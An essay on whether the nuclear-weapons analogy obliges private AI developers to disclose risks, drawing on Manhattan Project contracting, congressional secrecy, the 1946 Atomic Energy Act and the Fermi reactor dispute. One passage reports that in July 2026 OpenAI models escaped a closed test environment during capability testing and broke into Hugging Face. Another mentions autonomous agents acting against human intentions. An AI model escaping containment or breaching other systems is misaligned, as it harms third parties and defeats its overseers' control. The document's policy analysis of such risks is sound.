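# Public accountability of private AI developers: the nuclear-weapons analogy and the disclosure duties it implies

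## The argument from nuclear weapons and its terms

The nuclear-weapons analogy is the argument that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) resembles nuclear weapons closely enough for similar rules to apply to its developers. The United States government built the first atomic bombs, whereas private companies build most of the leading AI systems. The heads of several of these companies have compared AI with nuclear technology. The comparison raises the question of what a private company building something as dangerous as an atomic bomb would have to tell the public, and what it would have to tell the government.

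An AI model is a program produced by training on large amounts of data. Its model weights are the learned numbers that make it up, and anyone who has them can run it. A frontier AI developer is an organisation that trains models at or near the highest capability yet reached. Internal deployment is the developer's use of a model inside the company, whether or not the public can also use it. Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, would be an AI system about as capable as skilled humans across cognitive tasks.

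### The companies and their comparisons

As of late 2026, the main American frontier developers are OpenAI (which makes ChatGPT), Anthropic (which makes Claude), Google, Meta and Elon Musk's xAI. They compete with Chinese companies such as DeepSeek. "Private" here means outside government, so it includes publicly traded companies such as Meta and Google's parent. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI, Anthropic CEOs Sound The Alarm On AI Risks At UN* reported in September 2026 that OpenAI and Anthropic were also planning to list their shares. Listed companies must publish certain information, but these rules exist to protect investors, not to warn the public about what a model can do.

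Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has mostly used the nuclear comparison to talk about rivalry between states. In an interview reported in January by Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic CEO Says Selling Advanced AI Chips to China Is ‘Crazy’* (2026), he said that selling advanced AI chips to China is "a bit like selling nuclear weapons to North Korea". He made the same point that month in his essay *The Adolescence of Technology*. In June, he wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that all future geopolitical strategy must take shape around AI, "like nuclear weapons, but potentially even more so".

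For regulating companies, however, Amodei wrote in that June essay that the best analogy for now is to cars, airplanes or drugs, and that the agency to copy is the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies aircraft. He allowed that the most powerful systems might "perhaps relatively soon" look more like weaponizable nuclear materials and need harsher rules. Anyone who quotes Amodei in support of nuclear-style duties today is therefore going further than he does.

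Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has drawn on nuclear energy more than on nuclear weapons. OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), which he wrote with Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, proposed "something like an IAEA" for future systems far more capable than AGI. Inspectors from the IAEA, the International Atomic Energy Agency, check that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons. The new body would inspect AI systems, require audits and restrict deployment. The three men exempted the AI of 2023, whose risks they thought comparable to those of other internet technologies. Altman repeated the proposal in New Delhi in February 2026, according to the transcript in Digital Watch's *Keynote-Sam Altman* (2026). Musk made the oldest and bluntest comparison in a Twitter post of August 2014, before he had helped to found any AI company, when he called AI "potentially more dangerous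 than nukes".

These are interested parties. A chief executive who wants export controls, or who wants investors to believe his product is powerful, has a reason to compare AI to nuclear weapons. But a company's own beliefs matter a good deal in deciding what it owes other people, even if those beliefs turn out to be wrong. Amodei told the UN Security Council in September 2026 that badly managed AI could be "a risk to humanity as a whole" (The Times of Israel, *AI chiefs warn UN Security Council of security risks*). A company whose head says that can hardly claim that outsiders have no legitimate reason to ask what it is doing.

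### The argument in premises

None of these remarks explains why a developer should have to tell anybody anything. The argument that would explain it runs roughly as follows.

1. If a frontier AI system causes a catastrophe, most of the victims will be people who never agreed to the risk.
2. The developer knows far more about the system than those people, or their governments, can find out for themselves.
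3. Nobody could undo some of the possible harms, and no payment afterwards would make up for them.
4. The danger can exist before the developer has sold or released anything.
5. So the developer must tell outsiders about the danger beforehand, while they can still do something about it.

Societies allow many dangerous products without requiring much information in advance, because they have other protections. Each of premises 1 to 4 rules out one of those protections.

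A person who distrusts a power tool can withhold consent to its risks by not buying it, but refusing to use an AI model does not protect that person from an epidemic that a stranger starts with the model's advice. Deadly bioweapons were among the dangers Amodei raised at the Security Council.

Outside testing is another protection, and it depends on outsiders being able to learn what the maker knows. Amodei writes that AI companies have the greatest expertise on how to use their models. However, in *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution*, Makrehchi (2025) likens AI to nuclear technology partly because modern systems are often black boxes, with behaviours that emerge unexpectedly. If developers don't fully understand their systems either, the knowledge gap between them and everyone else is smaller than premise 2 suggests. I doubt that it closes, since developers still hold the test results and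 the records of what the model did.

Because of the opacity, a useful disclosure would have to include what the developer had failed to find out as well as what it knew.

The prospect of paying damages for an accident also makes companies careful, provided the harm is small enough for somebody to pay for. Makrehchi writes of "one-way doors", such as autonomous agents acting against human intentions or the use of models for biological attack. Premise 3 is the most speculative of the set. No AI system has yet done harm on that scale, and Makrehchi classifies the risks but does not estimate their likelihood. He also points out that past technological upheavals eventually became governable. Premise 3 is still what makes the argument specifically nuclear. A reader who rejects it can treat AI as an ordinary industrial hazard, which can also carry disclosure duties, as chemical plants do.

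Inspection at the point of sale fails if the danger comes earlier, and the evidence that it can is much firmer. ABC7 News' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AI singularity has arrived* reported, citing OpenAI's own statement, that in July 2026 OpenAI's models got out of a closed test environment and broke into another AI company, Hugging Face. This happened during a test of the models' capabilities, and no customer was involved.

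The argument also needs a moral principle that is missing from the list of premises: whoever puts others at serious risk without their consent owes them the information they need to protect themselves. Most people would apply this principle to the owner of a cracked dam above a village. But a full account of how a model helped to design a pathogen, unlike a warning about the dam, would also be useful to someone who wanted to cause harm with it. The bomb is an awkward precedent for openness, since the wartime government hid it from almost everyone, in part because it was so dangerous. The argument therefore has to specify which outsiders should be told, and what they should be told.

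### Accountability, disclosure and control

Public accountability is an organisation's obligation to explain its conduct to people outside it who can question it and impose consequences. Whether an arrangement qualifies depends on who answers, to whom, about what, and with what consequences. An aircraft manufacturer, for example, answers to the FAA about the safety of its designs, and the agency can ground the planes. A developer that voluntarily posts a summary of its safety tests on its website answers only to whoever reads the post, and only about what it chose to include. If it left out the worst result, a reader would probably never know.

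In his June essay, Amodei describes public worry in response to his warnings as "democratic accountability working as it should". Judged by the four questions, this is too generous, because worried readers cannot demand a document from Anthropic or penalise it for refusing unless a legislature gives somebody that power. He is more accurate in his January essay, where he writes that ordinary corporate governance exists to protect shareholders and prevent abuses such as fraud, and is "unlikely to be up to the task" of governing AI companies.

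In Open Forum's *Gods and demons*, David Wroe of the Australian Strategic Policy Institute argued that a company competes, sells and pays its investors, whereas a democratic state exists to serve all its people and answers to them. That is a good reason to involve governments but a weaker reason to rely on them alone, because an agency that receives secret reports is itself accountable only if someone can question it.

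A disclosure duty is a legal or moral obligation to give specified information to a specified recipient by a specified time. The information might be a safety framework, which is a developer's published account of how it assesses and limits catastrophic risk. It might be a safety case, which is a documented argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Or it might be notice of a critical safety incident, which is an event that a frontier AI law requires a developer to report to the authorities.

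The recipient makes a great difference. Suppose that a developer's tests show its new model can help a novice to make a dangerous virus.

- In public disclosure, the developer publishes the finding, and everyone can read it, including rivals and would-be attackers.
- Government insight means information for officials, often in confidence. The developer sends a health or security agency the full test results, and the public may hear nothing.
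- Control is the power to decide what a developer builds or how people use it. An agency with control could forbid the release of the model until the developer had fixed the problem.

In his June essay, Amodei asks for a version of each. He wants developers to disclose their safety procedures and tests, report safety incidents promptly, and submit to a government power to block or reverse a release. He presents transparency as the right policy for the years when the risks were still vague, and binding rules as the next stage. But transparency and binding rules need not arrive in that order, or together. A government running a secret weapons project has insight and control, while its citizens have no disclosure. It is also possible for citizens to have access to everything a developer knows when no official has the authority to stop that developer.

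People often move from arguments about who should control AI to arguments for disclosure. Wroe quotes Altman writing in 2026, on the weekend after the Pentagon's clash with Anthropic, that it might be better "if building AGI were a government project". At the Security Council, Altman said that "labs in San Francisco alone" cannot make the most important decisions. Both statements are about control, and a company could agree with both and still publish nothing. Altman came closer to a reason for disclosure in another part of the speech, which The New Republic's *Tech Bosses Warn U.N. AI Is “Risk to Humanity as a Whole”* quoted. He warned that a company that believes only it can be trusted with AI can use that belief to justify almost anything. If so, a company's confidence in itself is poor evidence that others should trust it, and outsiders need information they can check.

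### How scholars have used the comparison

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) surveys 43 academic and policy works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Sophia Hatz, a researcher at Uppsala University, searched two databases of scholarly journals, a preprint server and the open web for English-language studies, then followed up their reference lists. To be included, a work had to be mainly about AI risks or governance and draw explicitly on the nuclear domain. She excluded works that barely engaged with a nuclear case or theory, made no recommendations, or argued only for extending existing treaties to particular uses of AI, such as AI-enabled weapons.

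Under those rules, a paper arguing only that the comparison teaches nothing would have had trouble qualifying. The count of 43 therefore reflects how much scholars have used the analogy, but is not evidence of how many think it is sound.

Hatz sorts the works into four problem areas:

- the early development of a transformative technology and the first attempts to govern it
- international security risks and strategy
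- international institutions and agreements, with the IAEA as the favourite model
- safety regulation within a single country

Disclosure comes up mainly in the historical studies and the studies of domestic regulation. The historians disagree about secrecy. Katja Grace found that the physicist Leó Szilárd's attempts to keep fission research quiet had limited or ambiguous success. Toby Ord concluded from Soviet spying on the bomb project that the key ideas would leak even under very tight security. Waqar Zaidi and Allan Dafoe argued that secrecy can damage deliberation inside organisations and the trust that cooperation needs. The work on domestic regulation is newer and, in Hatz's reading, quite optimistic. It includes proposals that developers should have to show that risks stay below set thresholds, as nuclear operators do, and that they should decide in advance which events count as reportable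 incidents.

Her central finding is that much of this literature does not depend on AI and nuclear technology being closely alike. The analogy can supply concepts, as when Dan Hendrycks and colleagues adapted mutual assured destruction into "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", in which rival states hold back because each could sabotage the other's AI projects. It can also serve as a warning. Some scholars infer from the Soviet Union's rejection of the Baruch Plan, the 1946 American proposal for international control of atomic energy, that rivals will refuse any AI agreement that locks in one country's lead. The analogy also widens the range of policies that people will discuss, because serious officials once proposed handing dangerous nuclear activities to an international body.

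Hatz is persuasive about these uses, but a borrowed concept or a cautionary tale does not oblige a company to do anything. To support a disclosure duty, AI must actually resemble nuclear weapons, though only in the respects that the argument's premises specify. AI is software, has uses across the whole economy, and is harder for inspectors to detect than uranium, but none of these differences affects whether bystanders agreed to the risk. Another difference makes early warning more urgent. Makrehchi notes that models spread cheaply once someone releases the weights, whereas fission requires rare materials and complex infrastructure, so a warning that comes after release may come too late.

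Hatz also lists private industry's dominant role in AI, in contrast to early state control of nuclear technology, among the differences that limit the transfer of nuclear rules. This difference makes nuclear institutions harder to copy, but it is also why the question of private developers' disclosure duties arises. A state that owns a bomb project already controls it and has the information about it, so only the public would remain to be informed.

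## The atomic bomb project and the Atomic Energy Act, 1942 to 1946

The American government owned the wartime bomb project, but private companies designed, built and ran most of its factories. Ord (2022), in *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb*, puts the cost up to August 1945 at $1.83 billion, about two thirds of it for construction. At the peak in June 1944, contractors employed a little over 125,000 people. Ord also cites an estimate by Alex Wellerstein, a historian of nuclear secrecy, that about 500,000 people worked on the project at some point.

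The atomic bomb is an example of private companies building something extremely dangerous. A literal use of the nuclear-weapons analogy should start with what those companies had to tell people and what the government told people on their behalf.

### DuPont's contract

General Leslie Groves took charge of the Manhattan Project, the army's bomb programme, in September 1942. One of the two routes to a bomb used plutonium, a metal made in nuclear reactors, and nobody had yet built a working reactor. Groves wanted DuPont, a chemical company founded in 1802 to make explosives, to build and run the plutonium plants.

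DuPont did not want the job. According to the Department of Energy's official history *DuPont Company*, Groves told the company's executives on 31 October that no other company could do it and that the outcome of the war might depend on them. DuPont sent some of its best engineers to review the physicists' research for a week. On 10 November its officials told Groves that they had found no assurance of success. They said regular production was possible in 1945 if every assumption turned out well, but the odds were poor. According to the Nuclear Museum, it took a call from President Roosevelt to persuade DuPont's president.

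Groves issued DuPont a letter of intent on 1 December 1942, the day before Enrico Fermi's team in Chicago achieved the first controlled chain reaction. A "cost-plus-fixed-fee" contract later replaced the letter, under which the government paid all costs plus a set fee. DuPont set the fee at one dollar, agreed that any profit would go back to the government, and gave up all patent rights from the work. In return, the government indemnified DuPont against any losses or liabilities. DuPont's president, Walter Carpenter, also said the company did not intend to stay in the atomic weapons business after the war.

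DuPont's reputation explains much of this. The company had made forty percent of the smokeless powder the Allies used in the First World War, and critics afterwards called it a "merchant of death". Between 1934 and 1936, a Senate committee under Gerald Nye investigated the arms makers and publicly questioned members of the du Pont family about their wartime profits. According to the Department of Energy's history, DuPont accepted a fee of only one dollar because it feared the same accusations.

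Public accountability had an effect here, though a narrow one. The senators had asked about profit, so DuPont took precautions about that, but its terms did not commit it to telling the public about the danger.

DuPont's contract dealt with the danger of the work through an indemnity, which removed the usual deterrent of having to pay damages. At DuPont's request, Vannevar Bush, who ran the government's wartime science office, wrote to Roosevelt explaining why the United States was taking responsibility for the "unusual hazards" of the work. Roosevelt initialled the letter and DuPont kept a photostat, according to the passage of Groves's memoir reproduced in *Ever-present in our thinking was the sad example of the luminous watch-dial*. The company had therefore made sure, in writing, that the President knew about the hazards. People living downwind of the plants, at Hanford in Washington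 State, were given no such notice. The plants began releasing radioactive iodine into the air in the winter of 1944, and the Department of Energy made the records public only in 1986.

DuPont insisted on complete control of the plutonium work, and Groves gladly agreed because this spared him from coordinating a university laboratory with a manufacturer. But DuPont controlled only the engineering, as a contractor. The government owned the plutonium and the plant, which Time priced at $350 million, and it alone decided what to do with the bombs. DuPont remained free to leave, and in September 1945 it asked Groves to find a replacement. It promised to stay only until the end of October 1946, despite a strong plea from the Secretary of War. When the government asked it to build new reactors in 1950, the company accepted the same terms, according to Time's *How to Make a Buck*. Before accepting,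 it required a letter from President Truman confirming that national security needed the project.

Hanford accounted for about a fifth of the project's cost. Union Carbide ran the gaseous diffusion plant at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, which enriched uranium and accounted for another 26 percent. Tennessee Eastman, a subsidiary of Eastman Kodak, ran the electromagnetic plant there, which accounted for 24 percent. Stone & Webster, Westinghouse, General Electric and Chrysler built plants or supplied equipment, and the University of California managed the weapons laboratory at Los Alamos. Some of these contractors gave up their patents less readily than DuPont did. In its official history, the Manhattan District, the army unit in charge, described patents as a means of securing "the maximum control of the Project" and complained of contractors with "rigid patent policies".

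### What Congress knew

In late 1941 Roosevelt gave the broad decisions to a Top Policy Group of five people under him: Bush, the chemist James Conant, Vice President Henry Wallace, Secretary of War Henry Stimson and General George Marshall. Smyth admits in *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*, the official account that the government released in 1945, that written records of the period often left out plutonium and the bomb itself for security reasons. Where they did, nobody could later use those records to check decisions about either subject.

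Legislators' only means of control was the constitutional requirement that the executive get its money from Congress. At first the War Department used money that Congress had approved for other things, such as the Army Corps of Engineers, but by 1944 that was no longer enough. In Statecraft's 2024 interview *How to Hide the Manhattan Project*, the *New York Times* reporter Catie Edmondson says that Stimson, Bush and Marshall then asked House leaders for $800 million, to be hidden in a military spending bill. A separate meeting was held for the Senate. The bill listed the money as "expediting production", and seven or eight members of Congress knew what it was for. One senator was invited by telephone an hour before the meeting and told not to let even his staff know where he was going. Edmondson searched the record of the floor debates and found nobody who questioned the item.

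One reporter apparently had the chance to reveal the bomb project's funding. Sam Rayburn, the Speaker of the House, later recalled finding a congressman talking to a journalist who had just learned of the money. Rayburn told the journalist that a good American would not write about it, and the journalist did not.

The arrangement depended on other members not asking questions, but by early 1945 they had begun to. On 25 February Stimson's deputy, Robert Patterson, who was responsible for keeping the project funded, told him of "growing restlessness and impatience" in Congress (Patterson, 1945, *Memorandum for the Secretary of War*). Patterson could see why members were talking, since the project employed 120,000 people and was competing for scarce labour in their districts. Two weeks earlier he had told a House subcommittee in closed session that the project had cost $1.2 billion so far and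 was vital to winning the war. He had declined to answer several other questions, and the subcommittee had not objected.

Albert Engel, a Michigan Republican on the military appropriations subcommittee, was harder to satisfy. He had wanted to inspect the project a year before to check stories of waste, but Patterson had talked him out of it. On 24 February Patterson and Groves met him with two colleagues. Patterson told them he did not know what the project was himself. Engel replied that he had a duty to find out what the department was spending public money on, and that he would demand an investigation unless he learned more.

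The two colleagues suggested compromising on a rough breakdown of spending on land, roads, housing and industrial plant. Patterson recommended agreeing because this would satisfy Engel "for the time being". He also proposed letting two senators and two congressmen, chosen for their discretion, tour the main sites. The price of housing in Tennessee seems unlikely to have helped an enemy build a bomb, and Patterson's willingness to disclose it suggests that he thought so too. Some of what the department had kept from Engel was therefore secret only because it belonged to a secret project. Engel eventually toured Oak Ridge with other congressmen, after Truman became president and approved the visit.

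Truman had also been denied information about the project. As a senator he led a committee that looked for waste in war spending, and in 1943 he asked Stimson about one of the plants. When Stimson said that it belonged to a highly secret project, Truman told him that he need not say another word. At one point his committee decided to visit the installation at Pasco, next to Hanford, but the War Department refused. Truman became vice president in January 1945, and Roosevelt still didn't tell him about the project, although the previous vice president had sat on the Top Policy Group. Truman learned what the project was only after Roosevelt died that April. In *Atomic Fission Bombs*, a memorandum to Stimson dated 23 April, Groves (1945) put the power of each bomb at between 5,000 and 20,000 tons of TNT.

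The contractors' executives knew more about the project than most of the legislators who funded it. On 1 June 1945, executives from DuPont, Westinghouse, Union Carbide and Tennessee Eastman met the Interim Committee, which Stimson had set up to advise on the bomb's use and on postwar policy. The committee wanted to know how long the Soviet Union would take to build plants like theirs. The companies had no duty to inform the public, and secrecy rules forbade them to, but their executives could speak directly to the officials who were deciding what would happen to the technology.

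### What the Soviet Union knew

One test of such strict secrecy is whether it kept the information from rivals, and against the Soviet Union it largely failed. Ord dates the first major Soviet spying success to September 1941, when John Cairncross, private secretary to a British minister, passed on a summary of the MAUD report, the British study that had found a bomb feasible. American scientists saw the report's contents at about the same time. In March 1943 Soviet intelligence learned that reactors would make plutonium and that plutonium would work in a bomb. That was nearly two years before Patterson told three congressmen that he did not know what the project was.

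In 1944 Igor Kurchatov, the head of the Soviet programme, recorded that his latest batch of stolen documents came to about 3,000 pages. The physicist Klaus Fuchs, who worked at Los Alamos from August 1944, later passed on a very detailed description of the plutonium bomb. Historians often estimate that the spying saved the Soviet Union one to two years.

The secrecy also alerted Soviet physicists, who realised in 1940 that the Americans must be working on a bomb because the names of prominent scientists had started to disappear from the journals.

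Secrecy probably did hamper Germany. Szilárd, who first conceived of the nuclear chain reaction, persuaded Fermi not to publish his finding that graphite worked well in reactors. German scientists had measured graphite wrongly, so they relied on heavy water from a single plant in Norway, which the Allies repeatedly sabotaged. Ord is cautious even about this case, because Soviet scientists did publish accurate figures for graphite and the Germans seem not to have noticed. These cases support keeping particular technical results from an enemy in wartime much more than they support keeping a project's existence, cost and hazards from the legislators who fund it.

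### The risk of igniting the atmosphere

In the summer of 1942 the physicist Edward Teller raised the possibility that a single bomb test would kill everyone. An atomic explosion would be hotter than anything that had ever occurred on Earth, and the heat might make nitrogen nuclei in the air or hydrogen nuclei in the oceans fuse. If the fusion released enough energy to make the neighbouring gas or water fuse as well, the reaction would spread around the world.

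Robert Oppenheimer, who was leading the group, took this seriously enough to report it to his superior, Arthur Compton. Compton later recalled thinking that it would be better to accept slavery under the Nazis than to run such a risk. The physicists had to work out whether the burning gas would lose energy faster than it produced it. They concluded that it would, so any reaction would die out. They also concluded that Teller had seen a danger only because his assumptions were so pessimistic, and Teller agreed.

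They were right, and they did check, but everyone who checked was working on the bomb and wanted it to succeed. Ord points out that an ordinary academic paper gets more outside review than this calculation did. The best-known written version, a Los Alamos report by Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller, is dated August 1946, a year after the first test. It finds ignition very unlikely but ends by calling further work highly desirable.

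Sources disagree about how much the lack of review matters, given that the answer was correct. *Security Mindset in the Manhattan Project* defends the scientists because some of the best minds of their generation did the calculations and went over them together. It quotes Hans Bethe, one of those involved, saying decades later that he had been completely certain when he watched the test. Ord responds to this kind of confidence with the example of the Castle Bravo test of 1954. Los Alamos scientists expected that hydrogen bomb to yield 5 megatons. It yielded three times as much because one form of lithium in the fuel, which they had assumed would contribute nothing, contributed more than the other form did.

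Predicting a bomb's exact yield is harder than showing that a reaction falls well short of sustaining itself. But the Bravo error came from leaving out a reaction that mattered, and that kind of mistake would have been fatal in 1945. The scientists of 1954 made it despite having more knowledge and more time, so a group's certainty isn't good evidence that it has left nothing out.

Ord suggests two checks that would have preserved secrecy: a "red team" ordered to make the strongest possible case against going ahead, and a second group of physicists working on the problem from scratch. Wartime secrecy therefore explains why nobody published the calculation, but not why no independent group repeated it. In AI terms, the project had material for a safety case but no outside reviewers assigned to find fault with it.

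### The Franck Report and Szilárd's petition

Vannevar Bush told the atomic scientists in 1941 not to consider or suggest policy. Some of them did so anyway after Germany's defeat removed the danger that had brought them into the project.

On 11 June 1945 seven scientists at the Metallurgical Laboratory in Chicago, led by the Nobel laureate James Franck, signed a report to Stimson. They described themselves as a small group aware of a grave danger unknown to the rest of mankind. They predicted that no American monopoly would last and that a surprise attack on Japan would set off an arms race. They wanted the bomb to be demonstrated first to representatives of the United Nations, in a desert or on a barren island. They also doubted that the American public, if it understood the bomb's effects, would approve of the United States being the first country to use it.

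Franck took the report to Washington and, because Stimson was away, left it with Stimson's office. The Interim Committee had already recommended using the bomb on Japan without warning. It also asked its scientific panel (Oppenheimer, Fermi, Compton and Ernest Lawrence) to look for a harmless demonstration that would make Japan surrender, and the panel reluctantly reported that it could find none. The government thus considered the report's central proposal, but only through four insiders working in secret over a few days. The public could not read the Franck Report until 1946.

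Szilárd then petitioned President Truman directly. The petition, dated 17 July and signed by 69 others, asked Truman not to use the bomb unless Japan had been told the full surrender terms and had refused them, and to weigh the risk of an arms race. Truman never saw it. Szilárd gave it to Compton in July, Compton passed it to the army, and Groves kept it until 1 August, by which time Truman was at the Potsdam conference in Germany. Ord writes that it went through James Byrnes, the incoming Secretary of State, who opposed it, but Szilárd had met Byrnes in May. According to Ord, the petition's main result was to encourage Groves to act against Szilárd and to fire many of the signatories.

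The scientists had no outside body to appeal to. They could lawfully reach the President only through the officials whose policy they were criticising, and those officials could block a document by holding it for two weeks.

Szilárd also recalled Byrnes saying at the May meeting that the project had cost two billion dollars and that Congress "would want to know what we had got for the money spent". Ord rightly calls this a terrible reason for dropping a bomb. It also shows what can happen when officials don't account for a project until it is finished. Legislators who knew of the project in 1943 could have judged whether it was worth continuing, but those who first heard of it in 1945 would see a bill and ask for results, and an official who expected that reaction had a motive to produce some. Because this is Szilárd's recollection of another man's argument, nobody can say how much it influenced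 the decision.

### The Smyth Report

The first full public account came out on 12 August 1945, three days after the bombing of Nagasaki. Groves had commissioned it from Henry Smyth, a Princeton physicist who worked on the project. The report explained how the project had separated uranium, built reactors and made plutonium. It left out certain key technical details, including implosion, the method used in the Nagasaki bomb of squeezing a ball of plutonium with explosives.

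Smyth wrote in the preface that the report should be published because citizens bear the ultimate responsibility for national policy and need information to exercise it. Groves wanted it published for a more practical reason, because thousands of scientists were about to go home and he could not expect them all to stay silent. The report set the limits of what they could disclose. They could talk freely about whatever was in it, and the government could prosecute anyone who went further.

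It was hard to keep sensitive information out of the published account. The first printing included a sentence saying that a reactor's by-products can "poison" it, which Groves had meant to keep secret. The second printing left the sentence out. Soviet readers compared the two versions line by line, noticed the omission, and realized that the problem was important.

Both men may have been sincere in their reasons, and the report was far more candid than governments usually are about weapons. But it appeared after two cities had been destroyed, when citizens could still help decide what the United States did next with atomic energy but could no longer influence the decisions of the previous three years.

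### The 1946 Act

In October 1945 Andrew May, chairman of the House Military Affairs Committee, took up a bill that the War Department had drafted. Bush, Conant and Groves testified for it on 9 October, according to the encyclopedia article *United States Atomic Energy Act of 1946*. The bill, known as May-Johnson after its sponsors, would have let serving officers run atomic energy and set heavy penalties for security breaches. Many project scientists campaigned against it, and it stalled in the Senate. Senator Brien McMahon's rival bill put civilians in charge. It passed the Senate on 1 June 1946 and the House on 20 July, by 265 votes to 79, and Truman signed it on 1 August.

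The scientists got their civilian commission, but not the openness many of them had wanted. News of a Soviet spy ring in Canada broke in February 1946, while the Senate was still working on the bill, and senators rewrote its section on disseminating information as a section on controlling information.

The *Atomic Energy Act of 1946* made the new Atomic Energy Commission the owner of all fissionable material in the country, meaning plutonium, enriched uranium and anything else that could sustain a chain reaction. Private owners had to give theirs up in return for compensation. The Commission also became the sole owner of the plants that made such material, except for research facilities too small to produce enough for a bomb. Companies could still run the plants under contract, as DuPont had done. Private firms could not own power reactors that produced plutonium until Congress changed the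 law in 1954.

The Act banned patents on inventions useful only for making fissionable material or atomic weapons, and revoked existing ones, again with compensation. A patent normally rewards an inventor for publishing, so the ban removed an incentive to disclose as well as a private right.

The Act defined Restricted Data as all data on making or using atomic weapons, producing fissionable material, or using that material to generate power, except what the Commission decided was safe to publish. Restricted Data is secret from the moment it exists, whoever produces it, whereas an ordinary military secret becomes secret only when an official classifies it. On a plain reading, the rule therefore covered a calculation that a private physicist made at home. Anyone who passed on Restricted Data with intent to injure the United States could be sentenced to death or life imprisonment, but only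 if the jury recommended it. The Act also denied the data to Britain and Canada, which had contributed scientists and materials to the wartime project.

The Act did create disclosure duties, and some were demanding:

- Anyone who made an invention useful for producing fissionable material or for atomic weapons had to send the Commission a complete description, normally within sixty days, unless a patent application already described it.
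- Contractors that produced fissionable material had to report to the Commission as it saw fit and submit to frequent inspection.
- The Commission had to keep a new Joint Committee on Atomic Energy "fully and currently informed" of its activities, and to report to Congress every January and July.
- Before licensing any commercial use of atomic energy, the Commission had to report on its likely social, political, economic and international effects, and then wait ninety days while Congress was in session.

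The Joint Committee gave Congress more power to oversee atomic energy than it had in 1944. It had nine senators and nine representatives, with no more than five from each chamber belonging to the same party. It could summon witnesses and demand documents, and all bills on atomic energy went through it. A member like Engel could now learn what the money was for without threatening an investigation, but only if he sat on the committee. The ninety-day rule was stronger in one respect, because it required the government to set out the consequences of a new use before that use began, when Congress still had time to legislate.

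All four duties, however, are owed to officials or legislators. A company that made plutonium owed information to the Commission but not to the town next to its plant. The Joint Committee could question the Commission on the public's behalf, but its members could not share Restricted Data with voters, who therefore had little means of judging the committee's work.

Taken literally, the bomb project is a precedent for state ownership, with broad government access to information and very little public accountability until after the weapon was used. Applying the same rules to AI companies would not make them tell the public more. The history supports public disclosure indirectly, through the harm that secrecy did. No independent scientist repeated the calculation on which everyone's life depended, and people living downwind of Hanford learned only four decades later what they had been breathing.

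## Licensed nuclear power: how companies came to owe public disclosure

The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 ended the government monopoly established in 1946 by letting companies build and own reactors if they got a licence from the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC). The government kept ownership of the enriched uranium and plutonium inside the reactors until 1964. The AEC also continued to make nuclear weapons and encourage a civilian industry, so the agency that judged whether reactors were safe enough was also promoting their construction.

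A company that wanted to own a reactor had to ask the government for permission, and it had to hand over information to get an answer. Justice William O. Douglas, in *Power Reactor Development Co. v. International Union*, a Supreme Court case of 1961, reprinted the sections of the Act that set out what an applicant had to file:

- the amount, kind and source of the nuclear fuel
- the location and specific characteristics of the reactor
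- the applicant's technical and financial qualifications, character and citizenship, as far as the AEC asked for them
- anything else the AEC needed in order to find that the plant would adequately protect public health and safety

A company first got a construction permit and, after building the reactor, applied for a licence to operate it. The technical specifications became part of the licence, so a company that departed from them was violating its licence.

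Under the Act, the AEC received plenty of information about reactors but could largely decide what to tell the public. The first serious dispute over this discretion concerned a reactor near Detroit.

### The advisory committee's doubts about the Fermi reactor

In January 1956 the Power Reactor Development Company, a group led by Walker Cisler of Detroit Edison, applied to build a reactor on Lake Erie, about 35 miles from the centre of Detroit and 30 miles from Toledo. The company named it after Enrico Fermi. It was a fast breeder, a type that makes more fuel than it uses, and it was to be cooled with liquid sodium. The best account of the case is *Controlling the Atom* (Mazuzan and Walker, 1984), by two historians on the regulator's own staff.

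There was little experience with such reactors, and some of it was bad. A reactor should slow down as it heats up, but under certain conditions the AEC's small experimental breeder in Idaho had sped up. On 29 November 1955, during an experiment on this problem, an operator misunderstood an instruction and used the slower of two shutdown methods. The chief scientist hit the faster control, but part of the core still melted during the incident, which lasted about two seconds.

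The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, a panel of outside experts, reviewed the safety of proposed reactors for the AEC. In a letter dated 6 June 1956, the committee wrote that it knew of no facts showing the Fermi reactor to be unsafe at the site, but that there was "insufficient information available at this time" to give assurance that the company could operate it there without danger to the public. It also doubted that anyone could finish the necessary experiments before the company wanted to start operating, in 1959 or 1960.

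The members had agreed on a compromise text, though some were much more worried than others. Harvey Brooks, the Harvard engineering professor who led the subcommittee on the project, counted himself among the optimists. But this reactor had no prototype, and he warned in a follow-up letter that the main purpose of a prototype was to find the surprises that new technologies always produce, often in "matters of apparently trivial detail".

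The company had filed hundreds of pages about its design, and the public could read much of the application. But the AEC withheld the independent experts' opinion, which contained the most informed criticism of the company's case for the reactor.

### How the letter came out

Nobody had told Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy about the letter, although the AEC had a legal duty to keep the committee fully and currently informed. The letter came to light through a budget dispute. On 28 June Lewis Strauss, the AEC's chairman, told a House appropriations subcommittee that the company would break ground on 8 August and that he would attend the ceremony, although the AEC had not yet decided whether to allow construction. The next day another commissioner, Thomas Murray, read the letter's conclusions into the record to show that reactor research needed a bigger budget. Murray also told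 Senator Clinton Anderson, the Joint Committee's chairman, about the letter. Anderson recalled that Murray feared the AEC would ignore the warning and grant the permit.

Anderson demanded the whole letter. Harold Price, who ran the AEC's licensing division, opposed this. He told the commissioners that discussing the letter with committee members had changed his own understanding of it, so people who read only the letter would misunderstand it. The AEC also argued that releasing its advisers' opinions while a decision was pending would make the advisers less candid and independent, and their advice less valuable.

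The AEC sent Anderson the letter on 13 July but asked him to treat it as "administratively confidential". The Joint Committee returned the letter and demanded that the AEC send it again without conditions. Meanwhile, Anderson had described the letter to the governor of Michigan, G. Mennen Williams, who asked the AEC for a copy. The AEC refused on 17 July.

Price had a point, since a reader could easily take "insufficient information" to mean "dangerous". But the AEC could have dealt with that risk by publishing the letter with Brooks's explanation and its staff's reply. Secrecy did little to prevent misunderstanding, because Michigan's health commissioner had already heard about the letter from the press.

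On 1 August the commissioners voted three to one for a construction permit they labelled "conditional". The staff had argued that the company could solve the safety problems before it applied to operate the reactor. Harold Vance, who voted for the permit, acknowledged that the AEC would not ordinarily issue one until it was satisfied about safety. Murray asked that the press release mention the split vote, and the others refused.

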